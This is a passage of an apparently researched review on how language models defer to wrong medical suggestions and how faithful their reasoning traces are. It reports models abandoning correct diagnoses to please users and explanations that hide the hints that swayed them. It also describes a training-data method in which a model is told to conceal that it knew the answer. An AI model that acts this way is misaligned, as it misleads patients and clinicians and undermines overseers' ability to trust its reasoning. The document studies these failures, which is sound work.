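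The Instruct versions aren't a clean control either, because a model labelled "Instruct" may still reason in its answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct problems from a mathematics competition, and the model wrote almost 10,000 tokens per answer, with signs of reconsidering. It probably writes much less for a medical exam question.

### Larger models and the position of the expert

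Christophe and colleagues also tested six larger models from several developers. The table shows how many points of accuracy each lost. The last column shows the loss when the researchers moved the reference to the expert from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.

| Model | Plain suggestion | Expert in the user's message | Expert in the system prompt |
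|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.2 | 19.8 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4 | 10.9 | — |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.5 | 19.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The paper's text describes GPT-5.2 as one of two models that resist the expert's suggestion, with an adjusted score of 0.05 or less. But the table beside it gives 0.17, above the 0.15 that the text cites as a sign of Kimi K2's high susceptibility. That leaves GPT-OSS-120B as the only clearly resistant reasoning model. The paper suggests that this model's short, simple traces may protect it, compared with the elaborate ones of DeepSeek and Kimi, but leaves the question to future work.

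The length of a model's reasoning doesn't predict well how much accuracy it loses when an expert suggests a wrong diagnosis. Mistral Large 3, which the researchers ran in its Instruct version, without extended reasoning, lost about as much as DeepSeek. GPT-4o, which also lacks extended reasoning, lost less than half as much as GPT-5.2.

Moving the claim of expertise to the system prompt removed almost all of the extra damage in GPT-5.2 and most of it in Mistral and DeepSeek. The Thinking versions of Qwen3 showed almost no reaction to the claim there. Christophe and colleagues see this as a dangerous fragility, since moving one sentence changes the answer. But the wording changed too. The system prompt said that the model was an assistant to a medical expert, while the user wrote only "I think the answer is x". A user who vouches for an answer as an expert is making a stronger claim, and a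 model could reasonably give it more weight. At the very least, the result shows that the collapse depends heavily on how the user mentions the expertise.

The rationalization explanation has the least support. The paper reports no systematic coding of the traces, so readers can't tell how often a trace argued for the expert's answer, or whether the Instruct models' shorter explanations did the same.

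### Whether both results could be right

The two studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest. With a plain suggestion, the two larger Thinking models in Christophe and colleagues' table deferred slightly less than the Instruct models, the same direction Lopez and colleagues found in Qwen3. The studies disagree about suggestions from experts, for which the printed figures are unusable. If the bar chart is correct, several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

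The most promising explanation is the form of the suggestion. "I am a medical expert and the answer is B" gives the model nothing to examine except the speaker's claimed expertise. A clinician's list gives it several diseases to compare with the case, and a model with more room to reason can compare them more carefully. That study also told the models not to mimic the clinician. Reasoning models may have followed that instruction better, which would look the same as better medical judgement.

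A source's stated rank alone can sway a reasoning model. Fang and colleagues ran a control on GPT-5-mini in which they changed only the description of the source, keeping the wrong diagnosis, the wording and the preceding conversation the same. Final accuracy was 71.8% when the advice was attributed to neighbours and 64.9% when it was attributed to experienced clinicians. They kept the model at minimal reasoning effort, so it is not known whether more reasoning would have widened or closed that gap.

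Other tests differ on how much a user's claimed rank matters. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the odds of deference over several turns were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, and 2.19 times as high for a medical student. But in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, models deferred more to vulnerable users than to authority figures, and most to the medical student. The same model may therefore defer to some self-declared experts and not others.

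In MedMisBench, Zhou and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the damage from authority-backed claims in two models and increased it in two others. The form of the misleading material also seems to matter. Gemini 3 Pro's performance barely dropped when it was given a clinician's incomplete list, while the closely related Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly when given MedMisBench's invented medical rules. In a separate challenge experiment by Lopez and colleagues, giving no reasons made a wrong clinician more persuasive to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but less persuasive to GPT-5's chat version.

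Answer format probably explains some of the difference in size. In a multiple-choice test, a model can accept the suggestion only by giving up its own answer, whereas a list of seven diagnoses has room for both. But format can't fully explain why experts are so persuasive. Fang and colleagues asked for a single diagnosis without options, and clinicians' wrong advice still hurt all seven models' answers more than neighbours' did. They gave no misleading advice in their multiple-choice condition, so their study can't show which format makes models more deferential.

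The age of the models explains little. GPT-5 did very well with misleading notes, but the newer GPT-5.2 still lost 11.2 points when a self-declared expert suggested a wrong diagnosis.

### Switching reasoning on and off outside medicine

No published study seems to have done the obvious replication, which is to run one of the original Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using both a plain and an expert suggestion. It would cost little because the weights are public. Two later studies tested the effect of reasoning on more general material.

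Kraishan gave seven models 30 management scenarios, each in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature designed to bias the decision. The closest parallel to a suggested diagnosis is anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate toward it. Reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning, and within each model, the bias didn't reliably shrink as the model used more reasoning tokens. This counts against the idea that longer reasoning generally helps a model ignore irrelevant material. The study is small, though, with only five scenarios per bias, and an irrelevant number may not affect a model the way a person's opinion does.

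In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a user with a wrong belief. They added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is No" to 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search queries, some of them about health. Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite answered with reasoning on and off, and could reply "Uncertain" instead of yes or no.

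Reasoning made Qwen more likely to switch from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, but made DeepSeek and Doubao less likely to do so. With reasoning on, all three models changed a correct answer to "Uncertain" less often. However, they were more likely to adopt the user's false belief when they had initially been uncertain, and Qwen did so in 56.1% of those cases.

If the same pattern holds for diagnosis, reasoning would help the woman with the swollen calf when the model already recognizes a probable clot, because the model would be less likely to start hedging. It would harm her when the model can't decide between a clot and panic, because her remark would be more likely to determine the answer. This second effect is less certain, because a model that is still uncertain after reasoning at length has probably met a harder question than one that is uncertain after a quick answer. The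 two rates therefore describe different questions, and Liu and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the difficulty of the questions that remained uncertain.

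## Challenges after the diagnosis: resisting wrong and right corrections

When GPT-5 reasoned, a clinician's misleading notes reduced its accuracy only slightly. It may have weighed the notes well, or it may have become less likely to follow any suggestion, right or wrong. A second experiment by Lopez and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations. Each model first committed to a diagnosis, and then a clinician disagreed, arguing for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for an incorrect one if it was right.

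### A clinician who disagrees

Lopez and colleagues continued the conversations from runs in which the model had read an expert's notes and included the correct diagnosis in its list. They asked the model to choose the most likely disease on that list. The clinician then named a different disease, gave five reasons taken from the case, and asked the model to keep or revise its answer. A medical student wrote the reasons, and an experienced clinician checked them.

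The wrong diagnoses, or distractors, came in three qualities. For the woman with the swollen calf, a high-quality distractor might be pneumonia, which also causes breathlessness, pain on breathing in and low oxygen. A low-quality distractor is one that experts considered but the findings contradict, perhaps a cracked rib in someone with no injury. A poor-quality distractor is one that an inexperienced doctor might raise but an expert wouldn't list, such as a panic attack.

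The table shows how often some of the models gave way when the clinician supplied reasons and any wrong diagnosis was a high-quality one.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses corrected (corrigibility) | Correct diagnoses abandoned (susceptibility) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |
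| GPT-5, chat version | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |

GPT-4o and Llama accepted almost every challenge, right or wrong, so a clinician can learn very little from their agreement. Qwen3 Thinking was too resistant, rejecting 88% of the correct challenges even though each came with five sound reasons.

Of the 21 model variants, 20 were less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when the distractor was worse. The effect was weak in GPT-4o, which still switched to a low-quality distractor 88.8% of the time and to a poor-quality one 78.5% of the time. Llama was the exception, switching at least 95.7% of the time at all three quality levels.

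### Where GPT-5 becomes stubborn

According to Lopez and colleagues, more reasoning lowered GPT-5's corrigibility from 86.4% to 26.3% and raised its resilience from 54.3% to 93.8%. However, the first figure in each pair comes from the separate chat version. Across the reasoning model's four effort settings, corrigibility stays between 26.3% and 27.5% and susceptibility between 5.6% and 7.3%. The change therefore occurs between the two models, not gradually with longer thinking, and a difference in training could explain it, as with the misleading notes. Training could also explain the difference between the two Qwen3 models.

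Extra reasoning effort does not seem to have improved how the reasoning model handled challenges. Its susceptibility was already so low that it had little room to fall. But its corrigibility had plenty of room to rise, and if longer reasoning had helped the model judge arguments better, it should have accepted more of the correct ones.

Extended thinking apparently made Claude Opus 4.5 easier to argue out of a correct diagnosis, which is evidence that long reasoning does not always make a model stubborn. When challenged with a reasoned argument for a wrong diagnosis, the model gave up 33.9% of its correct diagnoses without extended thinking, 43.4% with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens, and 42.9% with a budget of 32,000. The comparison is slightly loose because each setting has its own set of initially correct runs.

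### Better judgement or a higher threshold

Whether GPT-5's chat version or the reasoning model is the better judge of challenges depends on the measure. The chat version has the larger gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong challenges, at 40.7 points compared with 20.1 for the reasoning model. But the reasoning model has the higher ratio, accepting correct challenges 4.2 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 1.9 times for the chat version.

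Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, offers a way to settle this. Suppose that every challenge has some persuasive force, and that a model switches when the force exceeds its threshold. Correct challenges should have more force on average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures judgement, and the threshold measures reluctance to change. If both kinds of challenge follow a normal curve with the same spread, the distance is

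*d′* = *z*(corrigibility) − *z*(susceptibility),

where *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations.

This calculation is the report author's, not Lopez and colleagues'. GPT-5's *d′* is 1.21 in the chat version and 0.90 in the reasoning version. Qwen3's is 0.85 in the Instruct version and 0.33 in the Thinking version. The threshold is higher in the reasoning versions, by about 1.6 standard deviations for GPT-5 and 2.4 for Qwen3. On these figures, the reasoning models update much less and are no better at telling a right correction from a wrong one.

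The drop in *d′* may not be real, because the two rates come from different cases and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to correct. The design adds to this problem because, in every run that counts toward corrigibility, the model had seen the correct diagnosis in the expert's notes, put it on its own list and then chosen something else. A reasoning model may have examined that diagnosis at length and rejected it, in which case the clinician was asking it to reverse a considered decision. The experiment also leaves out the runs in which the model hadn't thought of the disease at all, where a correction would help most.

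The difficulty of the remaining misdiagnosed cases probably isn't the whole explanation. In the main experiment, GPT-5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 43.9% of runs at minimal effort and 58.0% at low effort. Minimal effort should therefore have left more easy mistakes for the clinician to correct, yet corrigibility was practically the same at both settings.

A model can resist wrong corrections and still accept right ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* compares two small general models on questions outside medicine. When a user doubted a correct answer and suggested another without giving evidence, Llama-3.1-8B gave up its answer 70.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 17.1%. When the user supplied a reference note, Llama corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers and Qwen 53.7%. Qwen was therefore much more resistant to wrong corrections but only slightly less likely to accept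 right ones. The task was easier than the clinicians' challenges because only the right corrections came with evidence.

When that experiment presented the same notes as the user's own opinion, all four models corrected fewer of their mistakes, and Qwen's rate fell to 40.0%. Models may therefore be less likely to use correct information when it comes from a patient than when it comes from a document.

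A model that reasons well about the original question may still revise its answer poorly. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes small changes to the premises of logic problems and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Qwen3-1.7B answered 66.7% of the original problems correctly but only 46.7% of the revised ones. It coped well when a new premise supported a conclusion, but had more trouble when the edit removed or reversed support. Removing support resembles a familiar clinical situation, in which a new test result undermines the working diagnosis without pointing to another. These results are only suggestive, because they come from 30 problems and a very small model.

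### Reasons that persuade one model and put off another

Lopez and colleagues repeated the high-quality wrong challenges without any reasons. The clinician named the disease and asked the model to reconsider.

| Model | Correct diagnoses abandoned, with reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, chat version | 45.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 74.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 73.9% |
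| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 16,000 tokens | 43.4% | 43.5% |

Qwen3 Instruct mostly kept its diagnosis when the clinician merely asserted a wrong one, although it had seemed to agree with any correction. It changed its answer more often when the clinician gave reasons. Those reasons came from the patient's findings, so giving them weight isn't necessarily sycophancy, though the model failed to detect that they supported the wrong disease.

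Sonnet did the opposite and gave way far more often when the challenge came without reasons. Lopez and colleagues suggest that explicit reasons may prompt Claude to engage critically, while it may treat a bare assertion as carrying a clinician's authority. They add that the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. Thinking removed the difference in Opus, but only by making reasoned challenges more persuasive, and bare ones remained as effective as before.

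Every correct challenge in the experiment came with reasons, so the results don't show how the models would have treated a clinician who was right but didn't explain why. Models that often resist wrong assertions made without reasons might resist correct ones just as often. This matters for patients, who often can't give a medical argument. If the model had settled on panic and the woman wrote only "I think this is a clot in my lung", none of the corrigibility figures would apply to her.

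### When the stubborn model is the better choice

Whether to prefer the chat version of GPT-5 or the reasoning model depends on how often the person who disagrees is right. The calculation below is again the author's own. Suppose that exactly one side is right in each disagreement, and that the clinician is right in a share *w* of them. The clinician's challenges then change the share of correct final diagnoses by

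net gain = *w* × corrigibility − (1 − *w*) × susceptibility.

The table applies this to 100 disagreements.

| Disagreements in which the clinician is right | Net gain, GPT-5 chat version | Net gain, GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −19.3 | +0.3 |
| 40 | +7.1 | +6.8 |
| 50 | +20.4 | +10.1 |
| 80 | +60.0 | +19.8 |

The two are equal when 0.601*w* = 0.395(1 − *w*), so *w* is about 0.40. The reasoning model is the better choice below that value, and the chat version is better above it. For the two Qwen3 versions, the same calculation gives about 0.45. An experienced specialist is probably right in more than 40% of disagreements with a chatbot. Patients who dispute a diagnosis that looks correct may well be right less often, but the experiment didn't involve patients.

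This calculation treats a lost diagnosis and a missed correction as equally bad, but the lost diagnosis may be worse. A model that abandons a correct diagnosis removes the only objection to the clinician's wrong one, whereas a clinician whose correct suggestion is refused can still act on it. If abandoning a correct diagnosis counts as twice as bad as refusing a correction, the break-even point rises to about 0.57.

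The break-even point is also affected by the fact that the two models' corrigibility was measured on different cases. If the reasoning model's mistakes were harder to correct, its corrigibility on a shared set would be higher, making it the better choice over a wider range. Real clinicians' mistakes would probably narrow that range. The susceptibility figures come from high-quality distractors, and weaker ones would help the chat version more because it is more susceptible. In practice, *w* would also differ between the models, because a more accurate model is right in more of its disagreements.

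### Objections that supply no answer

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested ten models on 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 research questions answerable with yes, no or maybe. The user objects four times: first by expressing mild confusion, then by restating a doubt, then by offering a personal anecdote, and finally by questioning the AI's credibility. The five OpenAI models include both general and reasoning models.

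| Model | Kind | Diagnosis kept after one objection | Diagnosis kept after four | Yes/no/maybe answer kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general | 73.6% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | general | 84.3% | 48.8% | 8.7% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 98.3% | 85.3% | 12.1% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 93.4% | 83.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 93.0% | 83.3% | 17.4% |

The reasoning models kept their diagnoses far more often, but these percentages include both correct and wrong diagnoses, so they can't show whether the models kept the correct ones. The prompt for the follow-up turns also asked for a "consistent" medical assistant, and reasoning models may just have followed that request better.

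For the research questions, Kim and colleagues reported results separately for initially correct and initially wrong answers. GPT-5 gave up 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones, and the other OpenAI models also tended to give up correct answers more often. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models defend wrong answers more confidently. The answer "maybe" could explain much of the difference. They report that the OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it, and an answer that already expresses doubt is easy to keep when somebody raises more. If many of the wrong answers were "maybe", the models would keep them for that reason alone. GPT-4.1 fits this explanation, with the lowest initial accuracy of the ten models (40.0%) and the most lopsided result.

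The differences between developers are weak evidence about reasoning. Gemini models kept at least 81% of their diagnoses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 16.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 4.7%. However, Kim and colleagues ran Claude without extended thinking and capped its replies at 300 tokens, and they didn't set these limits for the other models. Gemini's good result also contrasts with MedMisBench, where a later Gemini model lost most of its correct answers when given fabricated medical rules. A model that withstands a sceptical user can apparently still be bad at spotting false claims.

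Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, found a similar advantage for a reasoning model from another developer. They asked nine models medical questions and then pressured them for three turns. DeepSeek-R1 kept its correct answers much more often than DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o gave up 96.2% of its correct answers under pressure from a simulated chief of medicine, but only 16.2% when the user asked it to verify them. The first figure is close to the 97.0% in Lopez and colleagues' experiment. These results cover only challenges to correct answers, so R1's advantage could again come from better judgement or from a higher threshold for changing an answer.

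### Medical models under challenge

None of the models in Lopez and colleagues' experiment had extra medical training. The closest substitute is a test of wrong challenges by Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*. They asked two versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and three general models 1,273 exam questions. After each answer, they followed up once by asking the model to recheck, telling it that somebody favoured a wrong option, or giving it a passage that made a wrong option look plausible.

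In the main run, the system prompt for the general models included a warning about doctors' blind spots, but MedGemma had no such warning. The table uses the fairer run, in which no model had it. It shows accuracy over all questions, averaged over several wordings of the recheck and the suggestion.

| Model | First answer | After a recheck | After a wrong suggestion | After a misleading passage | Same passage, presented as something the user found |
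|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 93.0% | 88.2% | 33.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.0% | 90.7% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.8% | 89.4% | 42.9% | 24.2% | 11.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 84.7% | 84.4% | 69.1% | 37.2% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.2% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 20.7% | 24.4% |

Medical and general models didn't form distinct groups in this test. After a wrong suggestion, MedGemma-27B lost much less accuracy than Claude and much more than GPT-4.1. The misleading passages severely reduced every model's accuracy, and MedGemma-27B ended up about level with GPT-4.1 although it had started eight points lower. MedGemma-27B was steady after a recheck, which is consistent with its low rate of change when a patient voices vague doubt, but GPT-4.1 was just as steady. The test didn't include the general Gemma 3, so the effect of MedGemma's medical training remains unknown.

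The ranking also depends on when the suggestion arrives. When Manczak and colleagues put wrong suggestions in the original question, Claude averaged 88.2% and MedGemma-27B 78.8%. When the suggestions came after the models had answered, Claude fell far below MedGemma. The wording also differed between the two conditions, so timing may not be the only cause. Still, a hospital that compared these two models using only a single-message test would rank them in the wrong order for conversations.

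MedGemma-27B's accuracy fell to 40.1% when the user wrote that an answer checker expected a particular wrong option, compared with 75.3% when a senior clinician favoured that option. Its training on exam questions, where the answer key is always right, does not easily explain this drop. The same remark cut Claude's accuracy to 32.1%, and the smaller MedGemma, which should also show any effect of that training, fell only to 58.0%.

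Xiao and colleagues provide a closer comparison by testing HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained to reason, alongside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model it was built from. This partly fills the gap in tests of HuatuoGPT against its own base. HuatuoGPT resisted wrong challenges somewhat better than Llama but still gave in most of the time. Its training in medicine and long reasoning evidently did not make it as resistant to correction as GPT-5 or Qwen3 Thinking, which is another reason to doubt that reasoning before answering explains those two models' resistance.

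## What the written reasoning says when a model gives in

When a reasoning model adopts a suggested wrong diagnosis, its written reasoning often contains an argument for that diagnosis, like the one that explained away the woman's swollen calf as an effect of her flight. Two different processes could produce such an argument.

The model may have been undecided when it started writing, considered her suggestion, weighed it badly and been persuaded. In that case, the reasons in the trace led to the answer, even though they were poor. Alternatively, the model may have rationalized, with her remark settling the answer before it wrote any reasons. More medical knowledge might help a persuaded model, because it would recognize that panic doesn't make a calf swell, but a rationalizing model could use the same knowledge to write a more convincing justification.

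Christophe and colleagues only suggested rationalization as an explanation, but other researchers have since read traces in bulk. *MamaReason* (2026) calls this a passive readout, because it records what is already written in a saved trace. In an active intervention, researchers change the trace, for example by cutting it short, and check how the model then answers.

### Pushback on 500 health questions

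In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues tested five open models on 500 questions from a collection of consumer health information drawn from US National Institutes of Health websites. For each question, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a plausible false claim, and a physician checked it. The user made this claim either with the question or after the model answered.

The researchers also varied the user's role (layperson, medical student, nurse or physician) and the support for the claim (none, one invented study, or invented guidelines and expert agreement). The system prompt contained the verified answer in half of the trials. They repeated each of the 48 combinations ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

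| Model | Kind | Gave in when challenged after answering | Gave in when the claim came with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | reasoning | 0.41% | 0.81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | reasoning | 2.69% | 0.15% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | general | 8.64% | 4.37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | general | 9.45% | 2.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | reasoning | 14.12% | 4.50% |

After pushback, the three reasoning models ranked first, second and last, and the two general models ranked third and fourth. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B is a Llama model that learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1. The full DeepSeek-R1 did well in Xiao and colleagues' test, so imitating a resistant model's reasoning may not pass on its resistance. The two tests are too different to settle this. None of the five models had extra medical training.

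When the user was a layperson, GPT-OSS-120B also gave in least often (0.33% of the time) and the DeepSeek model most often (9.78%). The user's rank strongly affected Qwen3, which gave in to 0.87% of challenges from laypeople and 5.08% of those from physicians.

GPT-OSS-120B also judged all 1.2 million trials, including its own. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of about 480 trials, but Ping and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out systematic bias in the judge.

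Across the five models, replies deferred to the wrong claim 2.8 times as often when it came after the model's answer (6.99%) as when it came with the question (2.53%). The scoring may explain part of this gap. When the claim was in the first message, the judge counted only replies that adopted it, but after pushback it also counted replies that substantially walked back the correct answer.

The odds of giving in varied even more between questions than between models. After pushback, a question one standard deviation more prone to deference than average had about 16 times the average odds, compared with 5.6 times for a model one standard deviation more prone. Models gave in most often on questions about epidemiology and risk factors, at 16.6% over both kinds of trial. These questions typically ask how many people a disease affects. A model can't work out such a number from other facts, so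 it may have little to check the user's figure against.

Only 93 of the 500 questions concern symptoms and diagnosis, and the rate for these is 5.5%. A typical one asks for the symptoms of a named disease, and hardly any seem to describe a patient whose disease the model has to identify. Unlike most of the test questions, the woman's case includes findings that count against her suggestion.

### Traces that return to the model's own answer

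Ping and colleagues then examined 235,765 reasoning traces from Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. They left out GPT-OSS-120B, the most resistant model, because it writes its reasoning as an outline. The system prompt contained the verified answer in all of these trials, including those in which the model gave in.

GPT-5.2 sorted the sentences of each trace into four groups: medical reasoning, evaluation of the user's claim or credentials, self-reflection (sentences about the reasoning model's own earlier claims), and everything else.

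After pushback, models gave in less than 2% of the time when their reasoning traces contained little self-reflection, and about 77% of the time when self-reflection made up more than 40% of the sentences. Few traces contained that much, so the 77% figure is imprecise. When the false claim came with the question, models gave in at roughly the same rate however much they reflected.

The mix of models can't explain the rise. With the verified answer in the prompt, the DeepSeek model gave in to about 12% of challenges and Qwen3 to about 2%. If self-reflection made no difference, the rate in the top group would be at most about 12%, even if every trace in it came from DeepSeek.

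The self-doubt in a model's reasoning could follow its decision to abandon a correct answer rather than lead to it. A model that is retracting its answer will usually mention that answer, while a model that holds firm can go through the medical facts again without doing so. The coding rules strengthen this effect because they count "the user pointed out that my earlier answer was wrong" as self-reflection, even though that sentence could simply introduce a retraction. In a five-sentence trace, two sentences that announce a correction are enough for self-reflection to reach 40%.

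The wording of the challenges may have contributed too. When users gave no evidence, they ended with "Are you sure about your previous answer?" When they cited invented sources, they asked the model to reconsider. The first wording draws attention to the model's own answer, and models also gave in to it most often (8.69%, compared with 5.67% for invented guidelines). A hard question could also make a model both doubt itself and give in. Ping and colleagues don't claim to know the direction of causation.

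They also kept only challenges to correct answers, so a model that reconsidered could stay right or become wrong, but could not correct a mistake. Developers who relied on the 77% figure and trained a model to stop re-examining its answers might also remove the self-correction seen in *Room to Reconsider*.

### Invented details for an invented study

On average, fabricated evidence had opposite effects depending on when the user cited it. Invented guidelines raised deference from 1.99% to 3.08% when they came with the question but lowered it when they came after the model's answer. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, since a single invented study raised its deference after pushback from 7.91% to 12.55%.

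Ping and colleagues illustrate the difference with two traces in which Qwen3 answers the same question about taste disorders and a nurse cites a fabricated study. In one, the nurse cites the study after the model has answered. The model devotes 62% of its reasoning to the nurse's claim and evidence, flags the citation as implausible and keeps its answer. In the other, the nurse cites the study along with the question. The model devotes 68% of its reasoning to medical content and only 20% to the user. It does not flag the study as fake, and it invents an author and a method for the study that appear to support the false claim.

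The second trace looks like rationalization, since the model supplied support that nobody had given it. But this isn't proof, because language models often produce plausible false details, and Qwen3 may have generated the study first and then relied on it. The example is also very rare, since Qwen3 gave in about 60 times in 60,000 trials when the prompt included the verified answer and the claim appeared in the first message.

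The researchers suggest that a separate second turn gives the model a chance to scrutinize the evidence. When the user cited fake sources, models spent 24.1% of their reasoning on evaluating the user after pushback and 18.2% when everything arrived together, a gap of about 6 points. Across all trials, including the third that had no source, the averages were 21.7% and 16.3%, so the gap without a source must have been roughly 4 points. Most of the extra scrutiny therefore appears even when there is no evidence to scrutinize, so the researchers' suggestion is a weak explanation for the reversal.

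### Wrong hints that the explanation leaves out

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used 100 medical exam questions to test whether three closed models mention a suggestion that changed their answer. They asked each question without a suggestion, then again with a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, and had the model explain its answer in two to four sentences.

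| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation cited the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The wrong hints lowered the models' accuracy by 65 to 74 points. Claude cited the hint in about half of its explanations, but it was about as likely to choose the hinted answer when it cited the hint (80.4%) as when it didn't (79.6%).

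Judging by MedMisBench, these losses are probably larger than a patient's guess would cause, because the line "Hint: the correct answer is B" sounds like it came from whoever set the question.

The zeros for ChatGPT and Gemini also cover only the short explanations that the researchers requested, and either model might have mentioned the hint in its hidden reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that, in open reasoning models, more than half of the traces behind hinted answers mentioned the hint when the visible answer did not.

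Afolabi and colleagues also tested, without any hints, whether the evidence that models cite affects their answers. Each model quoted the phrases it used in its reasoning, and the researchers blacked out one phrase at a time. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that models often write their explanations after choosing an answer. But exam cases tend to contain redundant clues. In the published example, the researchers blacked out a baby's "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the baby's silver hair is a strong clue on its own. A model that used every quoted phrase could still reach the same diagnosis without one of them.

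### From undisclosed hints to ambiguous ones

Research on undisclosed hints began outside medicine, and Young (2026) recounts its main steps in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct option. The models followed these features without mentioning them in their step-by-step explanations.

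In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Those low figures don't hold for reasoning models in general. Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 general questions, using the same six kinds of hint. Among traces that ended in the hinted answer, 39.7% to 89.9% disclosed the hint, depending on the model. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure than in the earlier test.

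The definition of disclosure matters most for the hint closest to a user's suggestion, a statement that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was correct. Young's main method, which used a judge to check whether the trace depended on the hint, found disclosure in 53.9% of cases. A second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "professor said", found it in 97.3%. Apparently almost every trace mentioned the professor, but the judge often found no sign that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A model could likewise write "the patient suspects panic" and then argue for panic on medical grounds alone, without revealing how much the suggestion affected its answer.

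Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a reasoning trace compresses a much larger computation, so a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They sampled many traces for each hinted question. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from a small Gemma model mentioned it was close to 90%.

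A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach almost the same figure, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone reading a single trace would usually see no mention of the hint. The other two small models stayed below 50%.

### Signs of rationalization in the text

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning that three small general models wrote with and without a suggested answer. Length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone were almost the same, so style gives readers little sign of the suggestion's influence. Patients are probably even less likely than researchers to notice a problem. In a study by Afolabi and colleagues, ten laypeople who read answers to real patients' questions rated the three models tested about equally trustworthy, while five physicians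 rated ChatGPT clearly more accurate than the other two.

On questions with a right answer, Feng and colleagues found that the most common sign of deference was a contradiction, in which the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and the conclusion switched to the user's. Invented facts and faulty calculations were less common. A contradiction is better evidence of rationalization than a bad argument is, because the stated reasons can't have led to the conclusion. For example, a model might write that the patient's calf, flight and oxygen reading all point to a clot, then diagnose panic.

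A consistent trace, however, doesn't show that the model reasoned before settling on its answer. *Med-Agentic* (2026) describes a way to produce training material for medical models in which a language model is given the correct diagnosis and writes reasoning that leads to it. The model is told to make the reasoning look like natural forward deduction and never to reveal that it knew the diagnosis in advance. A medical model trained on such traces could learn to write like a careful diagnostician whether or not it reaches its own diagnoses that way.

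*Talked Out of the Truth* looked at where signs of giving in first appeared in models' written reasoning about pathology images. The models sometimes began by changing their description of the image and sometimes by deferring to the user. Signs of giving in almost always appeared in the reasoning and the answer together. The same judges scored both, so this agreement may look stronger than it is, and the paper notes that it doesn't show which influences the other.

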